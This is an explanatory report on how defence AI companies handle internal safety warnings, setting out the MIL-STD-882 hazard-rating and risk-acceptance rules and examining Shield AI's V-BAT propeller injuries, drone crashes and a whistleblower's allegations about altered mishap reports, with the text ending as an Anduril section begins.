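# How military AI companies have handled internal safety warnings

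## How a safety warning is supposed to travel inside a defence AI company

Military AI developers are companies that sell AI software, or machines that run on it, to armed forces. Some, such as Shield AI and Anduril, do little else. Shield AI builds drones and the software that flies them, and Anduril builds drones, missiles, sensors and the software that links them. Both grew on venture capital and develop much of what they sell with their own money, before anyone has ordered it. Other companies started in civilian business and moved into defence later. Clarifai made its name in image recognition. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a defence ministry is one of their many customers.

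All of these companies employ people whose work includes warning of danger, and executives who can overrule them. In this report, an internal safety warning is a statement by an employee or contractor to someone in the company that a product, test, workplace or contract could cause serious harm. The US armed forces have had a written procedure since 1969 for one large class of these warnings, those about accidents with military equipment. The procedure shows who should have made which decisions in the disputes this report describes.

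### Safety staff and their powers

Safety staff are employees whose job is to find, report or stop hazards. At a drone maker they are flight-safety officers, quality inspectors and test engineers, while at a frontier AI developer they are mostly researchers who test models for dangerous abilities before release.

Their powers vary. Some can stop work on a shop floor or a test range. Some can ground an aircraft until a manager with the right authority clears it. Some sit on the mishap review board, the internal group that examines and records the cause of any unplanned event that injures someone or damages equipment. A seat on the board matters because the recorded cause influences the remedy. If the board records "operator error", the natural remedy is more training, whereas "exposed propeller" points to a new design, which costs far more and takes longer.

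A safety officer's powers come mainly from the company's own manuals and contracts, so they vary between companies. An officer at one start-up may be able to halt a flight immediately, while someone with the same title at another may only be able to email a concern.

### The military's method for rating a hazard

People in the American defence industry know the procedure by its number, MIL-STD-882. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists the current edition as revision E with a first change dated 27 September 2023. The underlying text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The 2023 change seems to have left the method alone, since the scope paragraph is nearly identical and a U.S. Air Force safety supplement that cites the changed edition still uses the High and Serious risk levels. According to a 2024 briefing at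 NDIA, the defence industry's trade association, a working group had identified 62 gaps in revision E, and the Air Force was to draft a revision F if the services agreed to one.

The procedure begins with a hazard, which is any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. Engineers then estimate how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is.

Severity has four categories. Catastrophic (1) means death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical (2) means permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. Marginal (3) means an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000 but less than $1 million. Anything less severe is Negligible (4). Each category also includes a level of environmental damage. A crash that destroys a $2 million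 drone but hurts no one is therefore Critical, as is an accident that permanently damages someone's hand.

Probability has six levels, A to F. The two ratings together make a code, such as 2B, and the Department's matrix turns each code into a risk level:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
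| B, Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable: so unlikely that one may assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated: cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

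Low appears only in the last column. A hazard that could make someone miss even one day of work is at least Medium until the engineers eliminate it.

The Department prefers measured accident rates to verbal descriptions when rates are available, and it generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million. A young company with a few dozen aircraft will rarely have reliable rates, so it has to use the verbal definitions, and people can argue about whether an accident "will occur several times" or is "likely to occur sometime".

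The standard adds a scale for software, the software control category, which grades a function by its autonomy, its command authority and its protection against faults. Engineers combine that grade with severity to decide how much analysis and testing the code needs. The standard therefore already takes autonomy into account, even though the 2012 text predates the companies' current AI.

Once the engineers have a rating they look for a fix, and the Department of Defense ranks the possible fixes by effectiveness:

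1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the sequence of events, such as a guard or an automatic brake.
4. Add devices that detect the danger and alert people to it.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Engineers are to move down the list only when the options above are not feasible or not enough. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, they are strongly advised, but not required, to avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. No amount of training or protective equipment can qualify a hazard for level F.

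### Who signs for the danger that remains

Some risk usually remains after mitigation. An earlier revision of the standard called this "residual" risk. Risk acceptance is the formal decision to proceed despite a known hazard, made by a named person with the authority to do so. It has to come before anyone exposes people or equipment to the hazard, a policy that an NDIA briefing dates to 7 March 2007.

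The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defence systems, lists who may accept each level of risk. Only the component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a service such as the Navy, or the Department's own acquisition chief can accept a High risk. Accepting a Serious risk requires someone at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. The program manager can accept Medium and Low risks. A representative of the users must also agree to High and Serious risks, in writing or by another formal means. In a test or demonstration, that representative is the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk.

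These signatories all work for the government, so on a program that follows the instruction, a company's chief executive can refuse to fly but cannot accept a High risk on the Navy's behalf.

In November 2025 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the program executive offices, according to Lopez (2026), *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*. Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* describes the same change in the Air Force. Presumably the new executives now sign for Serious risks. The instruction may not yet reflect the change, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no edition of it later than 2020. Local practice also differs. At one test complex, the U.S. Air Force lets the commander approve High risks without outside coordination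 and notifies two higher safety offices within five working days. It also relabels the standard's Serious risks as "Medium", so a hazard reported there as "Medium" may be Serious under the standard.

The contractor and the government must both have access to a hazard tracking system, which logs each hazard, its ratings, the fixes, the proof that the fixes work and every risk acceptance. The government can therefore see a test engineer's warning once it is in the log, but not while it stays in a chat thread.

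### A propeller on a ship's deck

Suppose a drone lands upright on a ship with its propeller still turning, and two sailors walk up to steady it. A test engineer sees a sailor's glove pass a few centimetres from the blade and reports it. This example is invented, though the Shield AI case centres on propeller injuries.

The safety team rates the hazard's severity as Critical because someone whose hand hits the blade could lose fingers, a permanent partial disability. Sailors will repeat the manoeuvre at every landing, and the team judges that an injury will occur several times in the aircraft's life, so it rates the likelihood as Probable. Together, the two ratings give the code 2B, which is a High risk. Before the next landing with people on deck, the Navy's acquisition executive has to sign off on the risk, and the command that supplies the deck crew has to agree.

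The company then redesigns the aircraft, adding wide legs so that the drone stands up by itself and a brake that stops the propeller at touchdown. The blade is as sharp as before, so the severity stays at 2. But nobody needs to approach a moving propeller any more, and if trials confirm this, the team can lower the probability to Remote. The code then becomes 2D, a Medium risk, which the program manager may accept. A different aircraft with no exposed blade would take the hazard to level F.

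A warning sticker on the fuselage is much cheaper, but it leaves the severity at 2. The company might argue that sailors who read it will keep their distance, lowering the probability by one level to Occasional. That would make the rating 2C, a Serious risk. The team must then validate that the sticker works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, and it's hard to see how it could show this for a wet deck at night with the aircraft tipping over. Without that evidence, the rating stays at 2B. Even with it, the company would be relying on a sign alone against a Critical hazard, which the Department advises against.

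If the hazard moves from B to C, the service's acquisition executive no longer has to sign for it. An official one level down signs instead, who is easier to reach and more closely involved with the schedule. An argument inside a company about whether an injury is "probable" or "occasional" can therefore also be about which official will be told of the hazard.

The result also depends on severity. If the team decides that the blade could reach a sailor's neck, the hazard is Catastrophic, and the aircraft with legs and a brake comes out at 1D, which is Serious, so the program manager can no longer accept the risk. If a sailor loses a finger after all the signatures are in place, and mishap reports show that the risk is higher than people had thought, the appropriate official has to accept the revised risk.

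### Government oversight of test flights, and its edge

Separate rules govern contractors' flights. Under the Ground and Flight Risk Clause, a standard term in many aircraft contracts, the Department bears the loss, subject to conditions, if an aircraft is damaged or lost while in the contractor's possession. John Gallagher, a contract safety specialist quoted in DVIDS's *Aircraft Operations processes reinforce the status quo*, says this relief "doesn't come for free". The contractor must submit its ground and flight procedures for government approval and accept surveillance of its daily operations. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which supervises suppliers for the Pentagon, carries out the surveillance, and its inspectors spot-check both the contractor and the agency's local team. DCMA's manual for this work, *Aircraft Operations* (2026), took effect in January 2026 and changed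 again in July.

The clause has long fit drone makers poorly. When the Department of Defense revised it in 2010, one commenter objected that it appeared to cover all aircraft, including unmanned ones, regardless of size or cost. Another feared that a contractor might avoid the flight rules by moving the work elsewhere. In 2023 the department was still clarifying which contracts should include the clause and how it applied where company crews fly.

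All of this depends on a contract. MIL-STD-882 binds a company when a solicitation or contract calls for it, and the flight clause also applies through a contract. A company that builds a prototype with investors' money and flies it before any sale may have no contracting officer to approve its procedures and no government program manager to accept the risks. Civil law still applies, with the Federal Aviation Administration overseeing the airspace and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration overseeing worker safety. But without that manager, the decision to accept a risk falls to whomever the company appoints, possibly the same executive who has promised the customer a delivery date.

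This gap matters more for venture-backed weapons makers than for the old contractors, because the venture-backed companies' business model is to develop products first and sell them later. It is harder to say exactly where the gap begins. If a company pays to develop a drone and the Navy then hires it by the flight hour, the drone could fall inside or outside the gap, depending on contract terms that outsiders rarely see.

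A wider gap is that the standard covers only unintentional harm. An engineer may think that a weapon will work as designed but should not exist, or that a ministry will use a language model for surveillance. The standard has no severity category for these warnings and gives no official the job of accepting the risk. Most of the disputes at Clarifai, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to this kind. Such warnings go through whatever process the company has created for itself. At frontier AI developers, that includes a safety framework, a set of published rules on which test results require safeguards or a halt.

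### Failure, disagreement and suppression

Press accounts of defence AI companies often run together three different things.

Drones crash and missiles miss, especially early in development, and companies may run tests to find such failures. A failure alone doesn't show whether anyone gave a warning.

A manager can also hear a warning and reject it with reasons. For example, the engineer may think an injury is probable while the manager, with the same data, thinks it is remote. If the decision went through something like the military procedure, there is a log entry with a rating, a name and a date. The manager may still turn out to be badly wrong, but someone with authority weighed the danger and took responsibility for the decision.

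A company can mishandle a warning by ignoring it, hiding it from the customer, or punishing the person who gave it. Such punishment, which can include dismissal or demotion, is called retaliation, and US law forbids some forms of it. The usual signs of mishandling are a hazard missing from the log, a customer who learns of an injury late, or an employee who loses their job soon after speaking up. These signs are not proof, because people who give warnings are sometimes dismissed for unrelated reasons, and a manager may have considered a warning without recording it.

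An executive can see disagreement where the employee who raised the warning sees suppression. Much of the argument in the individual cases is about which it was.

### How well a claim is established

Claims in these cases fall into four grades of evidence. A claim is "alleged" when it appears in a complaint to a court or agency, which gives one side's untested account. It is "reported" when journalists have published it based on documents or interviews. It is "acknowledged" when the company confirms it. Companies often confirm that an event happened but dispute who was to blame. A claim is "found" when a court or agency has examined the evidence and reached a conclusion.

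This report grades each claim separately, even within a single case. A company may acknowledge an injury, while the claim that its executives knew of the danger beforehand is only alleged. Some legal events also prove less than they seem to. A judge who lets a lawsuit proceed has normally assumed the plaintiff's facts for the sake of argument without ruling on whether they are true, and a settlement usually leaves the disputed facts unresolved. A company's denial is also evidence, but like the complaint it answers, it comes from a party with an interest in the outcome.

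This report covers seven companies: Shield AI, Anduril, Clarifai, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each sells AI or AI-run machines to armed forces, and each has a public record of a dispute over safety or of a serious failure that raises the question of what people inside knew. These cases can't be used to estimate how often companies mishandle warnings, because they became public when someone sued, leaked or resigned, and warnings that managers act on go unreported.

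The press has also criticised Helsing and Stark, two German makers of strike drones. The publicly known criticism concerns poor performance, and there is no public evidence that managers at either company overruled an internal warning. They are therefore not among the cases, although employees may have given warnings that never became public.

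## Shield AI's propeller injuries, drone crashes and whistleblower complaint

Ryan Tseng and his brother Brandon, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015. In 2021 the company bought Martin UAV, the maker of the V-BAT, a drone about 12.5 feet long that takes off and lands vertically, so crews can fly it from a ship. The V-BAT's propeller has since injured at least two people working close to it: a US Navy service member in April 2024 and a Romanian Navy official in May 2026.

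Shield AI acknowledges both injuries. It is much less clear what its employees said about the propeller beforehand and which executives heard them. Most of the detail about recent years comes from *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, an investigation by Jeans that Reuters published on 5 June 2026. Jeans interviewed 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and read a whistleblower complaint, a lawsuit over a hostile workplace, and company presentations. Fire records or video support some of his findings, while others come from two unnamed people or from one former employee who is suing the company.

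### A quality manager's lawsuit in 2022

The earliest publicly known warning about the propeller came about a year after the purchase. A former quality assurance manager sued Shield AI in 2022, according to eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers* (2026), which relies on Forbes here. The suit cited a "danger of propeller strike/injury to personnel" and blamed "unsafe blower handling".

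Two people later suffered this kind of injury, but the manager's concern only loosely matches those accidents. The manager was worried about the handling of a "blower", equipment that eWeek does not explain, whereas the 2024 accident happened as a drone was landing. Someone at Shield AI could have tightened the rules for the blower and honestly believed that this had solved the problem.

Whether or not the manager had raised the problem with colleagues before leaving, the lawsuit put Shield AI on notice of the propeller's alleged danger to people near the aircraft about two years before the first known injury. Lawsuits go to a company's lawyers, so it is possible that no V-BAT engineer read this one. eWeek does not report the outcome of the case or name any executive who dealt with the warning.

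### The injury in April 2024

A V-BAT was landing during a US Navy demonstration in April 2024 when a service member approached it and the spinning blades caught his fingers, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that he had three fingers partially amputated, while Fortune (2025) reports that he lost his fingertips.

DroneXL also reports that the sailor was assisting the landing. If so, the landing routine itself put a person within reach of a moving propeller, whereas "approached" could suggest that he had wandered somewhere he shouldn't have been. According to DroneXL, Shield AI later modified the drone so that it no longer needed a human to help it launch or land, so it presumably did need one before the accident.

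The company also added new landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. The military ranks design changes near the top of its list of safety fixes and signs at the bottom, so this was a mixture of strong and weak remedies. The redesign does not prove that the company was careless before the accident. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them. But the changes do suggest that a V-BAT could have landed without a helper earlier if the engineers had been given the time and money.

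The mishap hurt sales. Ryan Tseng told Forbes, in remarks that CFO Dive repeats, that it had delayed the decisions of many potential customers in the United States and abroad. Shield AI missed its financial targets for 2024. It had hoped to turn a profit in 2025 on revenue of more than $400 million, mostly from the V-BAT, but by mid-2025 it no longer expected to reach that revenue or make a profit. Concern about revenue gave executives a strong reason to make the aircraft safer, but also a reason to keep further bad news about it from buyers, which a former employee later accused the company of doing.

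### Forbes's report and the company's defence

In March 2025 Shield AI raised $240 million at a valuation of $5.3 billion and announced that Ryan Tseng would step down as chief executive but remain president. Gary Steele, who had run the software company Splunk, took over on 13 May. Forbes published its investigation of the V-BAT that same month, about two months after the announcement. CFO Dive covers both the leadership change and the injury but does not link them, so it would be a mistake to read the change as a punishment.

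Forbes reported that Shield AI had overlooked safety and that concerns about safety and reliability had accompanied its growth. eWeek and CFO Dive retell parts of the Forbes report, but neither names an executive who received a specific warning about the propeller and set it aside. Ryan Tseng was chief executive when the quality manager sued and when the sailor lost part of his fingers. He could have ordered a redesign at either point, but that doesn't show what anyone had told him.

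Kingsley Afemikhe, the chief financial officer, told CFO Dive that the company "strongly disagreed" with the claim that it had overlooked safety. He said it had invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the V-BAT's safety and reliability, and had taken corrective actions and passed two government safety audits since the accident. When Shield AI's own crews operated the drone for customers, he said, it had been fully mission capable 98.6 percent of the time over its lifetime, and seven of the last 11 deployments had reached 100 percent availability.

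The availability figures don't address the charge, because they measure how often an aircraft is ready to fly, not whether it injures the people who help it land. The audits are more relevant, but Afemikhe did not say which agency carried them out or what its auditors examined. Auditors could check that a company has written procedures and keeps proper records without considering whether the propeller needs a guard.

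In a different defence, Brandon Tseng told Forbes that the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures", according to eWeek. This claim is very hard to disprove because it excludes any injury in which someone broke procedure, however often that happens. If the procedures tell people to keep their hands away from a moving propeller, anyone whose hand touches it has broken them, even if the design makes that mistake easy.

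Ryan Tseng told Forbes in 2025 that the aircraft was now "tip to tail, just a radically better airplane", according to Jeans. This claim was easier to test, because if the improvements had dealt with the propeller hazard, a second injury of the same kind should have been unlikely.

### The Romanian Navy official

On 12 May 2026 Shield AI was running a training exercise on a boat off the Texas coast when a V-BAT propeller caught the hand of a Romanian Navy official. It severed two of her fingers and fractured a third, Romania's Ministry of National Defence told Reuters. She had operations in New Orleans on 12 and 16 May to reattach the fingers. Her condition then deteriorated, and she went to the Walter Reed military hospital in Maryland and was still there on 25 May. Jeans's article, published 24 days after the accident, was the first public report of it.

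Shield AI said that the injury resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not say which procedure was violated. Romania's ministry was still investigating and thought it too early to say who was at fault or whether anyone could have prevented the accident. The company may well be right, since it had access to the crew, the aircraft and the records, but its statement gives outsiders nothing they can check. Brandon Tseng had made the same argument the year before.

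Even if someone did break a rule, Shield AI was running the exercise, so its staff were presumably teaching that rule and watching whether the trainees followed it. An accident with another company's drone shows how a broken rule can be traced to the people in charge. In September 2023, the propeller of an MQ-9A Reaper killed Stephanie Cosme, a 32-year-old test engineer working for an Air Force contractor, during ground testing in California. That night an Air Force official told her family that she had failed to follow protocol, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit alleges racial and gender discrimination led to Air Force contractor's death*. Eight months later, her family learned that an Air Force accident board had found her trainer had rushed the job and instructed her improperly. Both statements can be true, but the first alone would have given no reason to change the training.

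If the V-BAT no longer needed a person to help it launch or land, it is unclear why her hand was near the propeller. She may have been doing something else, such as securing the aircraft after it came down. The boat may have carried a drone without the modification, or the people on deck may have kept helping even though the modification made it unnecessary. The ministry and the company have not publicly described what she was doing, so it is impossible to say whether the redesign failed or was bypassed during the exercise.

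Romania's navy signed a $30 million agreement for V-BATs in 2025 and told Reuters that the agreement remained in effect. Army Recognition reports that the United States was donating four aircraft, worth about $18 million, and that Romania planned to buy eight more. These figures come to around $4 million per aircraft, while Jeans puts the price of a V-BAT at about $1 million. The difference presumably pays for ground equipment, spare parts and training.

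### Crashes, a pause in flying and a near miss

By the time of the Romanian injury, Shield AI had been losing drones for many months. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of the company's own aircraft in 18 months. In September 2025, a V-BAT crash-landed on a runway in Portugal during a NATO-led event meant to showcase uncrewed systems. Jeans saw two videos of that crash. The best documented loss was a crash in Texas that started a grass fire and burned more than 40 acres. Jeans had fire records, interviews with emergency crews and two inside sources for it.

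In February 2026 the company announced that it was pausing flights for several weeks to investigate an especially bad run of crashes, including the Texas fire. The pause counts in Shield AI's favour, because grounded drones can't be used to train customers or test new features, and a management that cared only about its schedule would have kept flying. Jeans does not report who ordered the pause, what the investigators found, or whether customers also stopped flying. That same month, Vice President JD Vance admired the latest V-BAT on a visit to Armenia, to which the United States had just sold the drone. In March investors valued Shield AI at $12.7 billion, more than twice the figure of a year earlier. It isn't publicly known how much the Armenians or the investors knew about the crashes.

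The near miss happened in July 2025, while Shield AI was testing software meant to let the V-BAT detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees flew a Cessna, a small propeller plane, near the drone, which failed to detect it. The employees realised this and steered out of the way, two people told Reuters. One employee's young son was also on board.

A test like this needs a second aircraft near the drone, and finding that the software doesn't work yet is a legitimate result. Whether the safety margins were wide enough depends on the planned distances and altitudes, which are not public. Whoever allowed the boy on the flight, however, exposed him to a collision risk without any benefit to the test.

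Jacob Miller, the former employee who is suing, gives a harsher account. According to Claims Journal (2026), he alleges that the flight was unauthorised, that the evasive manoeuvre injured the child, and that Shield AI refused to report the incident. He also alleges that the company then promoted the pilot to Chief Standardization Pilot, a role that normally involves checking that other pilots follow the rules. Jeans cites two sources for the near miss and the boy's presence, although Miller could be one of them. Miller is so far the only source for the injury, the refusal to report and the promotion.

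### One drone in four, or ten mishaps

Shield AI did not comment on the crashes in its internal fleet. It told Reuters that customers' aircraft had had 10 "operational mishaps" since it upgraded the V-BAT in early 2025, and that mishaps are common for a drone of this kind. It also said it had a strong safety record and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. On 29 June, more than three weeks after the article appeared, the company published further figures in *V-BAT* (2026), an interview with Jeff Mabry, the new head of the V-BAT program.

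| Figure | Whose aircraft | What it counts | Period | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 of about 200 | Shield AI's internal fleet of upgraded V-BATs | Aircraft destroyed in testing or training | 18 months to June 2026 | Two unnamed people, in Jeans |
| 10 | Customers' | "Operational mishaps", without a definition | Since early 2025 | The company, in Jeans |
| 18,000 | The V-BAT in general | Flight hours | Since 2019 | The company, in Jeans |
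| More than 13,000 | The V-BAT in general | Missions | To June 2026 | Mabry, in Shield AI's interview |

More than 50 of about 200 V-BATs were lost, which is about one in four, or nearly three a month. At about $1 million each, the lost drones were worth some $50 million, though Shield AI presumably builds them for less than it charges. At that price, losing a V-BAT comes close to a Critical loss on the military's severity scale, even if the crash hurts no one and damages nothing else.

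The company's ten mishaps cover almost the same period as the fifty crashes, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different aircraft. Engineers test new software on the internal fleet and fly it in ways that a customer wouldn't, so it should crash more often. Some of its losses may show that the company is finding faults before its customers do. However, the company also uses the internal fleet for training, and a crash with a customer's crew at the controls could fall into the company's count or the customer's, depending on who owned the drone that day. The Romanian injury is one such case, because the injured person worked for a customer but the exercise was Shield AI's. The company hasn't said whether the injury is one of the ten mishaps.

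The two counts also differ in what they include. Mabry defined a mishap as any event that requires repair, damages property or injures someone, and said it does not always mean a crash. If the company used this definition for its count of ten, the count covered minor damage as well as crashes, and its customers may have lost few aircraft or none. But Mabry gave his definition after the company had given Reuters its figure, so "operational mishap" could have had a narrower meaning, such as one that excludes training.

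Mabry also said that most V-BAT mishaps cause only minor damage, which the company quickly repairs. If that is right, and more than 50 mishaps destroyed an aircraft, then V-BATs must have had more than 100 mishaps in all. The company has not published a total.

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of hours the internal fleet flew in those 18 months, which Shield AI presumably knows. The 18,000 hours can't be used instead, because they go back to 2019 and appear to include customers' flights. They can only set a limit. If the internal fleet had flown all 18,000 hours within the 18 months, which it certainly didn't, 50 crashes would mean one every 360 hours. The real interval must be shorter, provided that the 18,000 hours include internal flights at all. If the fleet flew 6,000 hours in that time, it had a crash every 120 hours on average, or every 60 if it flew 3,000. The ten customer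 mishaps can't be judged without customers' flight hours either, since ten in 1,000 hours would be a very different record from ten in 10,000.

Mabry said the V-BAT fleet had averaged more than ten flight operations a day since 2019, which would come to well over 20,000 by the middle of 2026, but he put missions at a little over 13,000. Either a "flight operation" is smaller than a mission, or one of the numbers is wrong.

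Jeans calls the internal losses "a high failure rate", while the company says mishaps are common for this type of aircraft. Neither gives figures for a comparable fleet, so a reader can't tell which description is more accurate. The company's count of ten mishaps also depends on its own mishap reports, which Miller alleges it falsified.

### Miller's complaint and lawsuit

Miller worked at Shield AI as a senior staff technical product development manager and sat on its mishap review board. In May 2026 he filed a whistleblower complaint with the Department of Labor's Office of Administrative Law Judges, which hears cases under several federal whistleblower laws. *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec* (Brewer, 2026) reports that on 28 May Miller also sued the company and Trey Lindsey, its senior director of customer operations, in federal court in Texas.

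Shield AI told Reuters that it could not comment on ongoing litigation but believed the claims "lack merit". It said it would vigorously defend itself against what it called an attack on the company and its mission. Lindsey did not respond to Reuters or Claims Journal. All the claims in the two filings are disputed allegations, and no ruling on them has been reported.

The allegation that matters most for other people's safety is about the mishap reports, which employees write and review after each crash. Miller says in his complaint that Shield AI falsified or scrubbed data in them to "create a falsely favorable narrative" about the V-BAT. He says the company then used the altered data to help win contracts with Naval Air Systems Command, which buys aircraft for the US Navy, and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. Ukraine declined to comment to Reuters. Naval Air Systems Command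 and the other militaries did not respond.

As a board member, Miller was well placed to see drafts of such reports and how they changed, but he is also a party to a lawsuit and has something to gain. Changing a report isn't falsification in itself. Investigators revise their conclusions when they recover more data from a wreck, and a first guess about the cause is often wrong. A judge would have to decide whether each change followed new evidence or only made the aircraft look better. Comparing the successive drafts with the flight data and the versions that customers received could settle this fairly quickly, but none of that material is public.

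Miller also alleges that Shield AI told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously in a test when a person was piloting it. Taking manual control can be a sensible precaution, and Miller would have no complaint if the Greek military had known about it. If the allegation is true, it concerns safety as well as honesty, because a military that believes it has watched the software handle a flight may later rely on the software in the same conditions. The aircraft's logs would presumably show whether a person or the software was in control.

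According to Claims Journal, Miller's lawsuit says that Shield AI removed him from the mishap review board "after his protected complaints on aircraft safety". A court has yet to decide whether the complaints were legally protected, and "after" does not establish that they led to his removal. To show that they did, Miller would need dates, the name of whoever made the decision, and the reason that person gave at the time. Claims Journal reports none of these. Still, if the company did remove him because he kept raising hazards, the board lost the person most likely to object to a favourable report, which would make the allegation about altered data more plausible.

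The accounts of how his job ended don't quite agree. Miller says the company placed him on "retaliatory administrative leave" in December 2025. Jeans reports that he alleges in both filings that Shield AI fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal, citing his lawyers, reports that he left about a month before the lawsuit. Brewer, writing on the day the lawsuit was filed, calls him an employee. These may be loose descriptions of one event, but the public evidence for the leave is stronger than for the dismissal.

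Much of the lawsuit is unrelated to aircraft. Miller accuses Lindsey of sexual harassment and of making threatening comments about him and other staff. He also says he audited his team's finances in the summer of 2024 and found evidence of fraud involving another employee. He removed that person from their position and put them on an improvement plan, and the person resigned. Miller says Lindsey and another senior official then tried to rehire the former employee, after the person had accused Lindsey and other senior leaders of harassment and unethical conduct.

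This makes the safety claim harder to judge. Even if a court decides that Shield AI punished Miller for speaking up, it will have to work out whether the company did so over his complaints about safety, harassment or fraud. The company could also argue that its dispute with Miller was about how he treated his staff. Miller blames the company's culture, and told Reuters that Shield AI was applying a "fake it 'til you make it" mindset to equipment that can badly hurt people.

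### Other employees, and an inquiry nobody has published

Miller may not be the only one. People with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that at least three employees who had raised safety concerns in the past 18 months "were fired, or have left the company". Near the top of the same article, Jeans writes that several such staff "were dismissed", and eWeek's retelling says the company either ignored or fired them. Both go further than the first wording, which would be true if Shield AI had fired one person and two others had found better jobs. It also leaves open whether Miller is one of the three. Three such departures would justify asking questions, but without names, dates or reasons they can't show a pattern of retaliation.

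Mabry described the opposite in the company's June interview, saying that at Shield AI "people are empowered to speak up, and we listen". He had been there for about a month, so he had not seen first-hand how managers treated a warning in 2022 or 2025. He did not mention the two propeller injuries, both of which happened on or around the aircraft, but he said that safety for uncrewed aircraft focuses on the people who work on and around them.

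In 2025 Shield AI hired the law firm Littler Mendelson to investigate claims of a hostile work environment and concerns about air safety, according to Miller and one other person. Reuters could not determine what the firm found, and the firm did not respond to a request for comment. Littler specialises in employment law and represents employers, so it is better suited to investigating the workplace claims than the safety concerns. Assessing those concerns takes flight data and engineers who can interpret it, and it isn't known whether the firm brought in any engineers.

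Shield AI paid a law firm to interview employees, which suggests that it did not simply want to ignore them. But what a law firm reports to its client is usually confidential, so the company could also learn what the firm found without having to share it. The timing of the inquiry may matter most for Miller's case. If it began before Shield AI put him on leave in December 2025, somebody senior already knew by then that employees were worried about air safety, and the company would find it difficult to argue that it had never heard of the problem.

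### The X-BAT award and the Pentagon's view of risk

Shield AI is now developing a much larger aircraft, the X-BAT, an uncrewed fighter jet that it expects to cost about $30 million. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, had recently awarded the company a contract for the jet. Jeans could not determine the contract's value. He saw an April 2026 pitch deck in which Shield AI asked the Pentagon for $500 million towards four prototypes by 2029. The company put the total cost at $1.3 billion, which would leave it about $800 million to cover.

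Shield AI told the Indian government in an April 2025 presentation that it expected the X-BAT to use the same flight controls as the V-BAT, so the V-BAT's crashes might be relevant to the larger aircraft. If faulty flight controls caused some of the 50 or more V-BAT losses, the X-BAT could have the same fault. Engine failures in the V-BAT would mean little for the X-BAT, which has a jet engine. The company has not published the causes of the crashes. The X-BAT also has no propeller to injure people, although a jet on a ship's deck has dangers of its own. At about $30 million, the loss of a single X-BAT would rate as Catastrophic on the military's scale, even if nobody were hurt.

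Reuters asked the Pentagon whether it was worried about the X-BAT's reliance on V-BAT technology. A spokesperson replied that risk is inherent to innovation and a critical learning process, and cited the department's mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale".

This is a reasonable view of prototypes. An uncrewed aircraft that crashes on an empty range hurts nobody and teaches the engineers something, and a company that never lost one would probably be testing too cautiously. But the spokesperson didn't distinguish between damaging an aircraft and breaking someone's hand. The department's rules require a named official to sign before a risk is accepted, and the spokesperson didn't mention such a decision for the V-BAT or the X-BAT. An official may well have made one, but a journalist can't tell whether that happened if they ask about a known hazard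 and are told only that risk is welcome.

The Navy is still paying for the new aircraft despite the 2024 accident and the Reuters investigation. Shield AI (2026) announced on 8 October that the Navy had added $150 million to an existing "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from most of the usual procurement rules. *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (Williams, 2026) reports the same sum. The Navy's share is now $200 million, and Shield AI has matched that amount, according to Daleo, in *Shield AI Builds Full-Scale Autonomous VTOL Fighter Prototype*. It isn't clear whether this agreement is the award that the Pentagon confirmed to Reuters, and it isn't public whether its terms require the military's procedure for rating hazards.

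The test plan itself looks careful. Daleo reports that the first prototype will begin on a trailer that launches the aircraft vertically and catches it when it returns. It will then hang from a crane, so that a stalled engine can't bring it down, and will fly free only after that.

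## Anduril's rocket motor plant, its failed weapons tests and its defence of failing fast

Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual reality headset, founded Anduril in 2017. It had more than 7,500 employees in March 2026 and a valuation of $61 billion that summer. Most public information about its safety problems comes from workers who spoke anonymously about a rocket motor factory in Mississippi, and from written findings by sailors, Air Force testers and an Army official. This section includes the military's complaints, although they are not internal safety warnings as this report uses the term, because they bear on Anduril's claim that it learns from its failures.

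WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* made the factory's troubles widely known in March 2026. It draws on interviews with 37 current and former employees and contractors, more than 20 of whom had direct knowledge of the production lines. All spoke anonymously, citing nondisclosure agreements and fear of retaliation from Anduril or their current employers. The general picture is probably sound given the number of sources, but many of the details rest on one or two of them.

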